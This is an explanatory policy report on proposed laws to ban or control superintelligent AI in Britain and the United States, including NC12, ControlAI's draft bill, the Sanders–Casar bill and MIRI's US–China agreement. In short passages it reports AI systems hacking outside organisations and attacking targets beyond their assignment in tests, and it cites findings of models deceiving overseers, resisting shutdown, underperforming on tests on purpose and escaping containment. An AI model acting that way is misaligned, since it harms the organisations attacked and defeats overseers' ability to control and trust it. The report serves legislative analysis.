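On 18 March, Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, proposed a narrower measure as an addition to a government bill, already before Parliament, that would update cybersecurity rules for essential services. New clause 12 (NC12) would have allowed ministers to make regulations giving themselves "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. ControlAI worked with Sobel on the proposal, which the press called a kill switch.

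UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have let ministers order a shutdown only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a breach or failure of important computer networks, and that this posed a "catastrophic risk". The term covers a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. Ministers would have had to explain a shutdown to Parliament within seven days, and the operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the order or award compensation.

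The regulations would also have required operators to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line open to ministers and rehearse shutdowns. These requirements are probably the most useful part of the clause, because an order achieves nothing if data centre staff do not know how to carry it out.

However, the clause covers only AI systems that a data centre makes available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services, so an unreleased model that caused an emergency while its developer was testing it would apparently not be covered. A shutdown in Britain would also not stop copies running abroad.

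NC12 would have required ministers to report every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies, such as systems that can escape human oversight and compromise national security, "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* claims that NC12 defines superintelligence and could have been the first law to do so, but the clause only mentions it as an example of a danger, and no offence or power in the clause depends on it.

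Eleven MPs co-sponsored the amendment: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. The Conservatives included George Freeman, a former science minister. MPs considered it on 16 June together with many other proposed clauses (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The House does not vote on every clause in such a group, and backbenchers often do not force a vote they expect to lose.

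New clause 12 seems never to have been put to a vote. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists three votes that day, starting with new clause 13. The House rejected that clause, which called for a strategy on dependence on foreign technology, by 255 votes to 77. When the bill reached the Lords, Kidron and Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to find out whether its rules for digital services covered AI models.

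### How the bill defines superintelligence

By then ControlAI had written a complete bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, and had invited MPs to introduce it. Sobel did so on 8 September. He told the Commons that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under human control, and borrowed the Brexit campaign's slogan about taking back control.

ControlAI's published draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* has 42 clauses. Parliament's official text may differ in detail, but Pinsent Masons' summary of the bill Sobel introduced matches the draft on the definition, the main offences and the duty to negotiate.

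Clause 3 defines a superintelligence as any AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. These authorities are the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, a court would not have to compare its intelligence with a person's, and a developer could not avoid the definition by showing that the system had behaved well so far.

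The draft's definition of superintelligence is broader than the ordinary meaning in one respect. An AI that could only hack might meet it if it could disable police or military networks. But prosecutors would struggle to prove that an unfinished system had this ability, and by the time the proof was clear, the authorities might no longer be able to prosecute anyone. The draft therefore also regulates "precursors", the things a developer would need or create on the way to superintelligence.

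| Precursor | What it covers | What the law would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Compute, and anything else that ministers add | Make designated providers record their customers and report their capacity |
| Skills | Hacking, harmful manipulation of people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology, all without real human direction | Make developers take precautions that ministers set, such as filtering training data |
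| Accelerants | Automated AI research | Ban it |

The draft does not limit compute. Any provider that suspected a customer of using its chips to break the law would have to report it, but a company could train a model of any size if it obeyed the other rules. MIRI's proposed treaty, by contrast, would cap compute whatever the model can do.

Under the bill's controls on skills, an improvement counts as "material" if a qualified expert would consider it a meaningful increase in the system's ability. Ministers would have to publish their reasons for each precaution, show that the rules restrict no more than necessary, and review that assessment at least every six months.

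The ban on automated research would affect AI companies soonest. It would apply when an AI system substantially shapes the goals, designs or methods of AI research and no person has approved them before each important stage. Researchers could still use AI assistants if they approved the plans. The ban's effect would depend on how carefully they read those plans, which an inspector would find hard to judge.

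### Offences and penalties

Clause 7 also makes it a crime to act with "reckless disregard" for the risk of developing superintelligence. Without this, a company could easily evade the ban on deliberate development by no longer describing superintelligence as its goal. Courts would presume that a substantial risk existed if a developer's work had materially improved one of the listed skills. Failing to follow the ministers' precautions would normally be enough to prove recklessness, if the failure was connected to the risk.

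Clause 7 also treats any activity designed to materially improve a listed skill as helping to develop superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence. On a plain reading, a British security firm that trained an AI to break into networks by itself, so that clients could find their weak points, would commit an offence that carries a life sentence. The prohibition would also bind the government, presumably including its intelligence agencies. Developers of general-purpose models would be at risk too, because new models often hack better than the ones they replace, even when nobody trained them to.

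| Offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Developing a superintelligence intentionally or recklessly, or deploying or operating one | Life imprisonment for individuals; for companies, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Automating AI research | The same |
| Failing to take the ministers' precautions on skills | A fine, which ministers would set |
| Concealing information, obstructing inspectors or ignoring orders | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
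| Failing to monitor customers for compute | A civil penalty |

The main corporate fine would have the same ceiling as the one in the Online Safety Act. A company with a worldwide turnover of £10 billion could be fined £1 billion, plus about £1.4 million for each day the offence continued. After a conviction under the main prohibition, the court would also have to confiscate the model's weights, the training data and the hardware, and normally destroy them. Individuals who shared responsibility for a company's offence would also be liable. Ministers would have six months to set up protection for whistleblowers.

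Inspectors could enter premises and test an AI system without letting its developer watch. The draft also revives the idea behind NC12 in a stronger form. If an AI system neared a dangerous level in one of the listed skills, ministers could order its developer to stop an activity for up to six months, and could renew the order, even if the developer had broken no law. This power would cover systems still in development, which NC12 apparently would not.

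In ControlAI's text, the clause that sets the fine for breaking the precautions mistakenly refers to a subsection that requires ministers to review their assessment. As written, the fine would apply to an offence that does not exist. Government lawyers or a parliamentary committee could correct that quickly, but the breadth of clause 7 would need substantive debate.

The offences apply only to work in Britain. If a company's London researchers designed a model and trained it in an American data centre, the company might still be liable, because a substantial part of the technical work would have taken place in Britain. It could avoid the law by moving the researchers abroad. In January, Harding had mentioned the fear that companies would move as a reason for ministers' reluctance to legislate. Google DeepMind, the most important AI developer based in Britain, has an American parent company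 and would find it easier to move than most.

### From a national ban to a treaty

Clause 32 connects the national ban to the campaign's international aim. Under it, the Home Secretary "must seek to secure" an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence worldwide and restrict its precursors. The agreement should include verification, terms for countries that join later, and measures to persuade those that stay outside.

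The bill would require the government to host or co-host at least one ministerial meeting on superintelligence in each half of the year, and to work with the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The government would also have to report to Parliament every year on its efforts to negotiate. The first report would have to state its negotiating objectives and assess which international forums it could use. A later government that had lost interest would still have to hold the meetings and explain its lack of progress to MPs. If the bill passed, British diplomats could also offer it to other countries as a model.

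The duty cannot compel another government to attend talks, let alone agree. It also requires ministers only to try. A court might order a minister to hold a meeting the act required, but it could hardly decide whether the minister had negotiated hard enough. Even a much more precise duty can achieve little. A 2015 British act required ministers to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid every year. In 2021 the government cut aid to 0.5%, and the act required only that ministers explain the shortfall to Parliament.

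The draft gives these duties to the Home Secretary, although the Foreign Secretary normally leads on treaties and another department is responsible for AI policy. Clause 34 requires the government to plan what the armed forces, intelligence services and police would do if someone built a superintelligence in Britain or abroad, and to test those plans every six months.

Britain's influence would depend on whether the United States and China cared about its example. Leong told the Lords that American companies are the main providers of frontier models and that Britain relies on agreements with some of them for access. Britain would therefore give up less under a ban than the United States would, so American negotiators might not regard a British ban as much of a concession. Sobel sees Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, as its opportunity, and wrote in July that AI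 safety should be on the group's 2027 agenda. The government could arrange that without passing a bill.

### Why the bill is unlikely to pass

Most British laws begin as government bills, because the government controls most of the time in the Commons. Backbenchers can bring in private member's bills, but the House debates them on only 13 Fridays in a session. Priority goes to the bills of the 20 MPs who win places in an annual ballot. The ballot for this session opened on 20 May (Hansard, 2026).

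Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule instead, which gives an MP ten minutes to argue for a new law and allows one opponent to reply. The slot gets attention because it comes on a weekday when the chamber is busy. UK Parliament (2026) lists his motion after ministerial statements on Israel-Palestine and online safety. If the House allows the MP to bring in the bill, it has its first reading, a formality without debate, and the MP names a Friday for the second reading, the first full debate and vote on whether the bill is a good idea. A bill that passes then goes through committee scrutiny, two more Commons stages and the House of Lords.

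Sobel's bill had its second reading set for Friday 13 November. Ballot bills usually take up the time on such Fridays. When time runs out, the clerk reads the titles of the remaining bills, and a single MP can stop any of them by shouting "Object". The MP in charge must then choose another Friday. The Climate and Nature Bill, which the campaign group Zero Hour persuaded 192 MPs to support, was stopped this way in 2025, according to the record on Westminster Brief. Its sponsor had to put off the debate until 29 May 2026, but the session ended before then and the bill lapsed.

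A bill that reaches a debate can still fail if its opponents keep talking until time runs out. Supporters can force a vote only if at least 100 MPs vote to close the debate, and on Fridays most MPs are in their constituencies. ControlAI's public list named 44 MPs. No report by early December suggested that Sobel's bill had got past its second reading.

A few private member's bills have led to major social change, including those that legalised abortion and abolished hanging in the 1960s, but both needed extra time from the government. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often introduce such bills to raise awareness. By that standard Sobel's bill succeeded quickly, because it made the government take a public position on a ban.

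### The letter to Burnham and the government's answer

*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on 8 September, before Sobel spoke, that ministers would not support the bill because it was not the "right approach", but were exploring narrower action on risks to national security. The next day Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham in the Commons about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

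Two days later, the letter from more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to reverse his government's position and back Sobel's bill. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also wanted him to build "a coalition of the willing" for an international agreement. The signatories included Goldsmith, John McDonnell, who was one of the Labour sponsors of NC12, and Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland who had supported a moratorium in the January debate. The government repeated that the bill was not the right approach, without specifying whether ministers objected to the ban itself, the criminal penalties or Britain acting before other countries.

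The letter shows that support for a ban extends beyond the 12 sponsors of NC12 (including Sobel). It has about three-quarters as many signatories as the 93 Westminster parliamentarians who backed ControlAI's milder statement, although the two groups are not identical. The signatories come from both houses, but only MPs can vote on the bill in the Commons.

### The frontier AI bill that Labour promised

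Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. This was much less than a ban, and the party won a large enough majority to keep that promise.

There was still no bill by November 2025. When asked in Parliament what powers over superintelligence the government was considering, Lloyd answered that ministers took the possibility seriously but that existing rules already covered AI (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). The following month Sobel blamed competing priorities for the delay. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), he proposed making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal in the government's own bill, which would have given the ban a government majority and as much debating time as it needed.

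In the January debates, peers from several parties complained about the delay. Lord Colgrain, a Conservative, argued that the uncertainty was bad for business because companies were preparing for strict rules that never came. Leong said he personally thought it would be very difficult to cover everything in one AI bill. That is a fair objection to a law on every use of AI, but Labour had promised rules for a few companies.

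Lord Holmes, a Conservative, had tried to fill part of the gap with a private member's bill on AI regulation, introduced in the Lords in March 2025. It did not become law, and on 4 June 2026 he was still asking ministers whether they saw a case for a bill covering all sectors. Later that month an MP asked for limits on dangerous systems in "the promised AI Bill", saying that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to withdraw two of its models from everyone who was not a US citizen. The example supports regulation less clearly than the MP suggested, because a British law could not have kept those models available.

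In July, when asked in the Lords about AI legislation, a minister pointed instead to a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The bill was meant to ensure that regulation helped the economy benefit from AI. In September, more than two years after the election, the government was still only exploring its narrower measures on national security. It had not yet put binding rules on its own frontier developers when Burnham called for international guardrails on 30 November.

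## The superintelligence bill in the US Congress

Two weeks after Alex Sobel introduced his bill in London, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a stricter one in Congress. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit superintelligence in the United States and halt work on the most advanced ordinary models until a new government department had written rules for them. The sponsors argue that AI companies are losing control of what they build, citing the summer's incidents in which systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked into other organisations.

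### Dates and status

Reports give two dates for the bill because the sponsors launched it twice. On 3 September, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office announced "forthcoming legislation" in a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which came with a short summary. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that Sanders introduced the bill that day, but there was no bill yet. Forkast noted at the time that the legislation had no number, committee or list of cosponsors.

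The sponsors published the text and introduced the bill on 23 September, according to the press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. That afternoon, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unnumbered. The Senate version is now S. 5493.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Casar a cosponsor, but House members cannot cosponsor a Senate bill, so he is the lead sponsor in the House. Neither Roll Call nor the Associated Press named any other sponsor when the bill came out. The Associated Press report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder AI rules.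 There was no sign of a hearing or a vote by early December.

### What the bill would prohibit

The bill would ban any system that meets either of two tests for superintelligence, one based on performance and the other on power. The sponsors narrowed the performance test between the two launches. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, included any system that could "match or exceed" people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September a system had to exceed human performance "across most domains". The power test covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. The power test closely resembles the definition in MIRI's draft treaty.

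The sponsors' summaries do not specify which humans an AI must outperform to count as superintelligent. An AI that outperforms an average adult in most fields is much easier to build than one that outperforms the best specialist in each of them.

A separate prohibition is likely to affect companies much sooner. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. The bill describes these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and hacking is another. *Roll Call* also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and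 a system's ability to modify its own functions.

The pause would start immediately and cover advanced AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that this means systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is ten times MIRI's limit. But outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, so every frontier developer would have to stop.

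The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Federal departments are rarely fully staffed, and the Senate could prolong the pause for years by refusing to confirm the department's leaders. A president who wanted to end it quickly could fill the posts and issue weak rules.

After the pause, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it to the public. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from existing systems and the destruction of any superintelligence.

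Individuals who broke the prohibitions or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, though federal law is harsher there, with a minimum of 25 years for building an atomic weapon without authority. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

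Finally, the bill would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence worldwide through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. The new department would work with the State Department on the agreements. Sobel's bill would put a similar duty on the British Home Secretary, but in the United States the president decides whether to negotiate. Congress can, however, impose export controls by law and without a foreign government's consent, though they might reduce Beijing's interest in an agreement.

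### A current model under both bills

OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. Two days earlier, the company had said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. Astra is a hard case because it has some dangerous abilities, but few people would call it a superintelligence.

| Question | Sanders–Casar bill | ControlAI's UK bill |
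|---|---|---|
| Is Astra a superintelligence? | Arguable under the performance test; no under the power test | Probably not, unless it could disable police or military networks |
| What follows from its hacking ability? | The model is illegal | Its developer must take precautions that ministers set |
| What follows from its ability to do AI research? | The model is illegal if it can automate research or greatly accelerate it | Using it to run research without human approval is illegal |
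| May the public use it? | No | Yes, if its developer follows the precautions |
| May its developer train a successor? | Not during the pause, and afterwards only with a charter | Only if the work does not aim to improve listed skills and is not reckless |

Whether Astra meets the performance test could depend on which people a court compares it with. Astra is better than most people at mathematics, programming and many written exams, so a court that compared it with an average adult could decide that it exceeds human performance in most domains. A comparison with leading specialists would probably lead to the opposite decision. The wording of 3 September would have covered Astra more easily, since Astra plausibly matches people in a broad range of tasks.

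Few people would say Astra meets the power test. OpenAI's agents broke into one company in July, which is very far from disempowering humanity.

The British definition is harder to apply because it depends on whether a system can seriously damage national security by getting around the authorities. The Next Web reported in September that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Astra before release with its hacking safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment unprompted. That result would probably justify strict precautions under Sobel's bill, but it would not prove that Astra could defeat the police or the army.

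The precursor lists explain most of the difference. Sanders and Casar would ban a system because of its abilities, whereas ControlAI's UK bill mostly regulates what people do to develop or use those abilities. Sanders and Casar say today's models already "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. *Reason* concludes that their bill would outlaw the AI that frontier companies develop now. It concedes that people could dispute whether a recent doubling in the pace of Anthropic's progress counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

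The ban on possession would also affect people outside the companies. Apollo Research found in 2024 that some leading models would deceive their overseers, and deceiving humans is on the bill's list of banned abilities. On a plain reading, someone who keeps a downloaded model with that ability would be breaking the law, even if the model is several years old. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Specialised medical software would probably remain legal, but researchers who use a frontier model would lose it.

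The department can supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which suggests that the sponsors do not want to destroy every model with a precursor. However, while developers can train a model to refuse a request, nobody has a reliable way of removing the underlying ability to deceive.

Reason also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do instead of the harm they have done. Governments already ban nerve agents and homemade explosives on the same basis. A stronger objection is that the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Models sometimes develop abilities that the engineers who trained them didn't expect, and it is unclear how much testing the engineers would have to do to avoid a charge of recklessness. ControlAI's UK bill also punishes recklessness, but it gives developers a list of precautions to follow.

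The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 to 2004 also defined some of its targets by their characteristics, and gun makers responded by selling similar rifles without the banned features. AI companies would find it harder to remove banned precursors from their products, because hacking and research skills improve along with the general ability their customers pay for. Banning precursors is therefore better suited to stopping frontier development as a whole than to stopping only the dangerous part.

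### ControlAI's draft

ControlAI has given congressional offices in both parties a bill that would ban superintelligence but not restrict other AI, including other advanced models. Pinsent Masons reports that ControlAI is also working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

The difference follows from Miotti's view that only superintelligence threatens human extinction. If he is right, a pause on other models would have major drawbacks, and the danger would return as soon as the new department allowed training again. Sanders and Casar also object to the power of what they call "AI oligarchs" and want federal oversight of advanced AI in general, which a ban on superintelligence alone would not provide.

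A narrow draft should also be easier to offer to Republicans. A conservative who feared superintelligence would have to accept a new cabinet department and a federal charter for companies to vote for S. 5493. Some would probably also distrust the sponsors. In March 2026 Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. ControlAI does not support such moratoriums. Sanders has some allies on the right, however. Axios notes that he and Steve Bannon both oppose data centres, and in September they attended the same conference on AI legislation.

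It is hard to ban superintelligence without affecting other AI. ControlAI's UK bill also regulates precursors to superintelligence, because a ban on the finished system alone might apply too late. An American law with the same provisions would change how OpenAI and Anthropic work now, even if it let them keep their existing models.

### Narrower bills

Most other proposals in Congress would test or study AI instead of banning it.

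| Bill | Lead sponsors | What it would do | Consequence for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Ban superintelligence and precursors; pause advanced AI | Prison or dissolution |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Josh Hawley (Republican) | Test advanced AI in an Energy Department programme | Fines from $1 million a day |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | Publish guidelines on the safe use of AI agents | None, because the guidelines are voluntary |

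Gottheimer and Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, also on 3 September. Common Dreams reports that it would direct the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for organisations that deploy AI agents. The bill responds to the same hacking incidents as the Sanders–Casar bill, but the July attack began inside OpenAI's own security test. Voluntary deployment standards would have helped only if they covered internal testing and OpenAI had followed them.

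Hawley's bill is the most substantial of the alternatives. He introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. The bill would give the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons design laboratories, 90 days to set up a testing programme. According to CongressDocket, the programme would include classified tests, attempts by expert testers to defeat a model's safeguards, and reports to developers on the risks. It would also develop ways to contain dangerous systems.

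LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* explains that the "adverse AI incidents" covered by the bill include loss of control and "scheming", such as a model hiding its true abilities. The Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for a permanent oversight system within 360 days. The programme would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Hawley's bill would make testing compulsory for Astra but would not automatically impose a ban. It could still help campaigners, because its testing programme would have to help Congress evaluate the risks of superintelligence. Officials who had spent several years testing models for loss of control would be better able to decide whether one met a legal definition of superintelligence. But MIRI and ControlAI doubt that there is that much time, and the bill would let companies keep training models in the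 meantime.

Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, has a bill on the possibility that AI could develop aims of its own. His office's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* claims that "virtually no research" addresses this problem. That is an exaggeration, since AI companies and several independent groups employ people to study the problem, though they spend far less on it than on making models more capable.

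Interest in these milder measures is fairly broad. ExecutiveGov reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up pending AI oversight bills. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group concerned about the risk of superintelligence, praised Sanders and Casar but would not endorse their ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping.

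### Whether an American ban would help China

The main argument against the bill is that Chinese companies would keep working while American ones stopped. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

This objection is strongest against the pause, because staffing a new department and writing its rules would almost certainly take longer than the roughly six months that Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might need to catch up. Export controls could slow Chinese companies by limiting their access to chips, but they can't stop training on chips already in China, and Chinese developers have found ways to train good models with less computing power.

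Casar replied that every other industry has to follow rules set by someone else, and that companies should not decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. This is a good reason to regulate American companies, but it does not address the point about China.

In his reply, Sanders accepts that avoiding the most dangerous AI would require cooperation between the United States and China, and points to Ronald Reagan, a fierce anti-communist who negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison supports talks better than it supports his bill, because Reagan did not disarm first. The United States had deployed its own missiles in Europe before the Soviet Union agreed to the 1987 treaty, which removed a class of missiles from both sides. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for something closer to Reagan's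 example, an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

Supporters can also argue that the race is not worth winning. If nobody can control a superintelligence, an American one is as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one, and a pause deprives the country of nothing it could have used safely. Opponents mostly reject that premise. They expect the winner to control the technology, or at least to gain a military and economic advantage from models short of superintelligence. The United States would lose that advantage under S. 5493, because the bill's pause also covers those models. ControlAI's narrower draft is less open to this objection, although a ban on automated research would still slow American companies.

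Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States was ahead of China in AI "by a lot". If he is right, the country has some time to write rules before it loses the lead.

### Trump's opposition and the White House Accord

Any bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. He has preferred voluntary arrangements, such as the process he created by executive order in June for companies to share frontier models with the government before release. By mid-September, Axios reported, he was saying the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

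His administration also worked against new AI regulators abroad. Forkast reports that on 1 and 2 September all G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise governments not to create new regulatory bodies specifically for AI. On 3 September, Sanders and Casar proposed a cabinet department for AI.

On 29 September, six days after the bill's introduction, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to "self-police". The companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. He later chose Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

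The accord does not stop anyone from building superintelligence. Outside auditors might still give Congress better information than it has now if they published what they found. But opponents of S. 5493 can now point to the accord and argue that the industry has already accepted oversight. Sanders and Casar had answered that argument in advance in their press release of 3 September. They listed past promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and complained that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to keep them. That complaint is somewhat too sweeping, because OpenAI did pause some training for two weeks in August, but the companies decided for themselves when to stop and resume.

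### The midterm elections and the next Congress

The sponsors wrote their bill partly for the November 2026 elections. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that they wanted it to be a top priority if Democrats won back the House and Senate. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, adds that progressives also hoped Democratic presidential candidates would take it up. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said. Some possible 2028 candidates were already offering milder plans. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight.

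Sanders complained that AI companies were putting tens of millions of dollars into the midterms. The largest fund, Leading the Future, supports candidates who favour light regulation. It began in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Both groups campaigned over how strictly to regulate AI, and neither called for a ban on superintelligence, so the election results cannot show what voters thought of a ban.

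No realistic election result could have made S. 5493 law. Democrats and the independents who vote with them held 47 of the 100 Senate seats before the elections, and only about a third of the seats were on the ballot, so they could not expect to win the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. Even a bill that Trump was willing to sign would normally need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. S. 5493 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

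After the elections, Casar began promoting a narrower proposal. On 6 November, the day after METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In an interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" on RSI alone, which he thought might even win Republican votes. He would not need those votes for a symbolic bill, so he seems to want one that could pass.

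A ban on recursive self-improvement would be closer than the full bill to what others have called for. ControlAI's UK bill contains one, protesters outside Anthropic's offices called for one in November, and Amodei has proposed a "speed limit" on the same process. Such a ban would also leave existing models in public use, if Casar's new bill banned the practice and not every system capable of it.

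Casar would first have to define recursive self-improvement. When asked how a ban would work, he referred to S. 5493, which uses the term once and never defines it. Engineers at AI companies already have models write much of their code, and a person usually approves the result. Congress would have to decide which stages of the work a person must still approve, as ControlAI did in its UK bill.

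## MIRI's route through a US–China agreement

Under the draft agreement that MIRI's Technical Governance Team produced in November 2025, the United States and China would stop developing superintelligent AI together and then recruit other countries. The team wants to avoid a ban that stops American companies while Chinese ones continue. Each country would check the other's compliance instead of relying on its word, but both governments would first have to want an agreement.

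### Why the two superpowers come first

Most frontier AI development happens in the United States and China, so an agreement that left out either one would last only until that country caught up. Scher and colleagues also expect nearly every other state to join them, because so many depend on the two for trade and technology. A small council could also change the rules quickly as AI develops.

That speed would leave other countries with little say. Under Article XIV, amendments take effect once the Executive Council's members agree, and the council may ignore recommendations from anyone else. If the council kept only its two original members, a country that joined the agreement would accept rules that the United States and China could change without its consent.

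Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for an agreement does not exist. They wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to halt AI development, and they repeated the admission in the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) names three developments that might change this: a crisis or near miss, a surge of public support for regulation, or a better understanding of the danger among policymakers.

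MIRI expects governments that accept its view of the danger to support an agreement out of self-interest. Scher (2025) points out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that nuclear weapons give a country an advantage over its enemies, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too. A government that believed this would lose nothing by giving up superintelligence if its rivals did the same, but one that expected to control the technology would see a decisive military advantage and keep going. Leaders therefore have to share MIRI's pessimism about alignment, because general worry about AI is not enough.

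The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was arguably a near miss of the kind MIRI describes. The US and Chinese governments had agreed to talk about AI by late September, but neither had publicly proposed a halt by early December.

MIRI argues that Beijing would be receptive to an agreement. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists, including Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control". In September TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, warned that AI's recursive self-improvement might outpace human control. TC260 also covered industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, deliberately underperformed on tests and broke out of containment.

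These statements show that the Chinese government takes loss of control seriously, but none of the quoted officials asks for a ban on superintelligence or a cap on training. MIRI chose the quotations to show China's willingness, so they are not a balanced sample of Chinese policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that Chinese leaders' immediate priority was innovation for economic growth. It thought the government backed CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, mainly to gain a place in international discussions. China has also repeatedly asked for AI governance under the United Nations, which is very different from a council of two countries.

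### The steps MIRI wants taken now

An appendix to MIRI's report lists measures that governments could take immediately, grouped by purpose. It rarely specifies who should act, though most of the measures would fall to the US government. The table gives the main ones in order.

| Purpose | Step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare for an agreement | Find the world's AI chips and start tracking them | No government has announced a register |
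| | Develop chips that can prove where they are and what they are computing | Partly taken: Nvidia has optional location software |
| | Keep advanced chipmaking in a few countries and coordinate export controls | Partly taken: US controls date from 2022 |
| | Avoid building covert data centres | Impossible to confirm from outside |
| | Set up AI hotlines between Washington and Beijing | Announced in September 2026 |
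| | Agree standards with China on open-weight models that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction | None announced |
| | Share the locations of large data centres | None announced |
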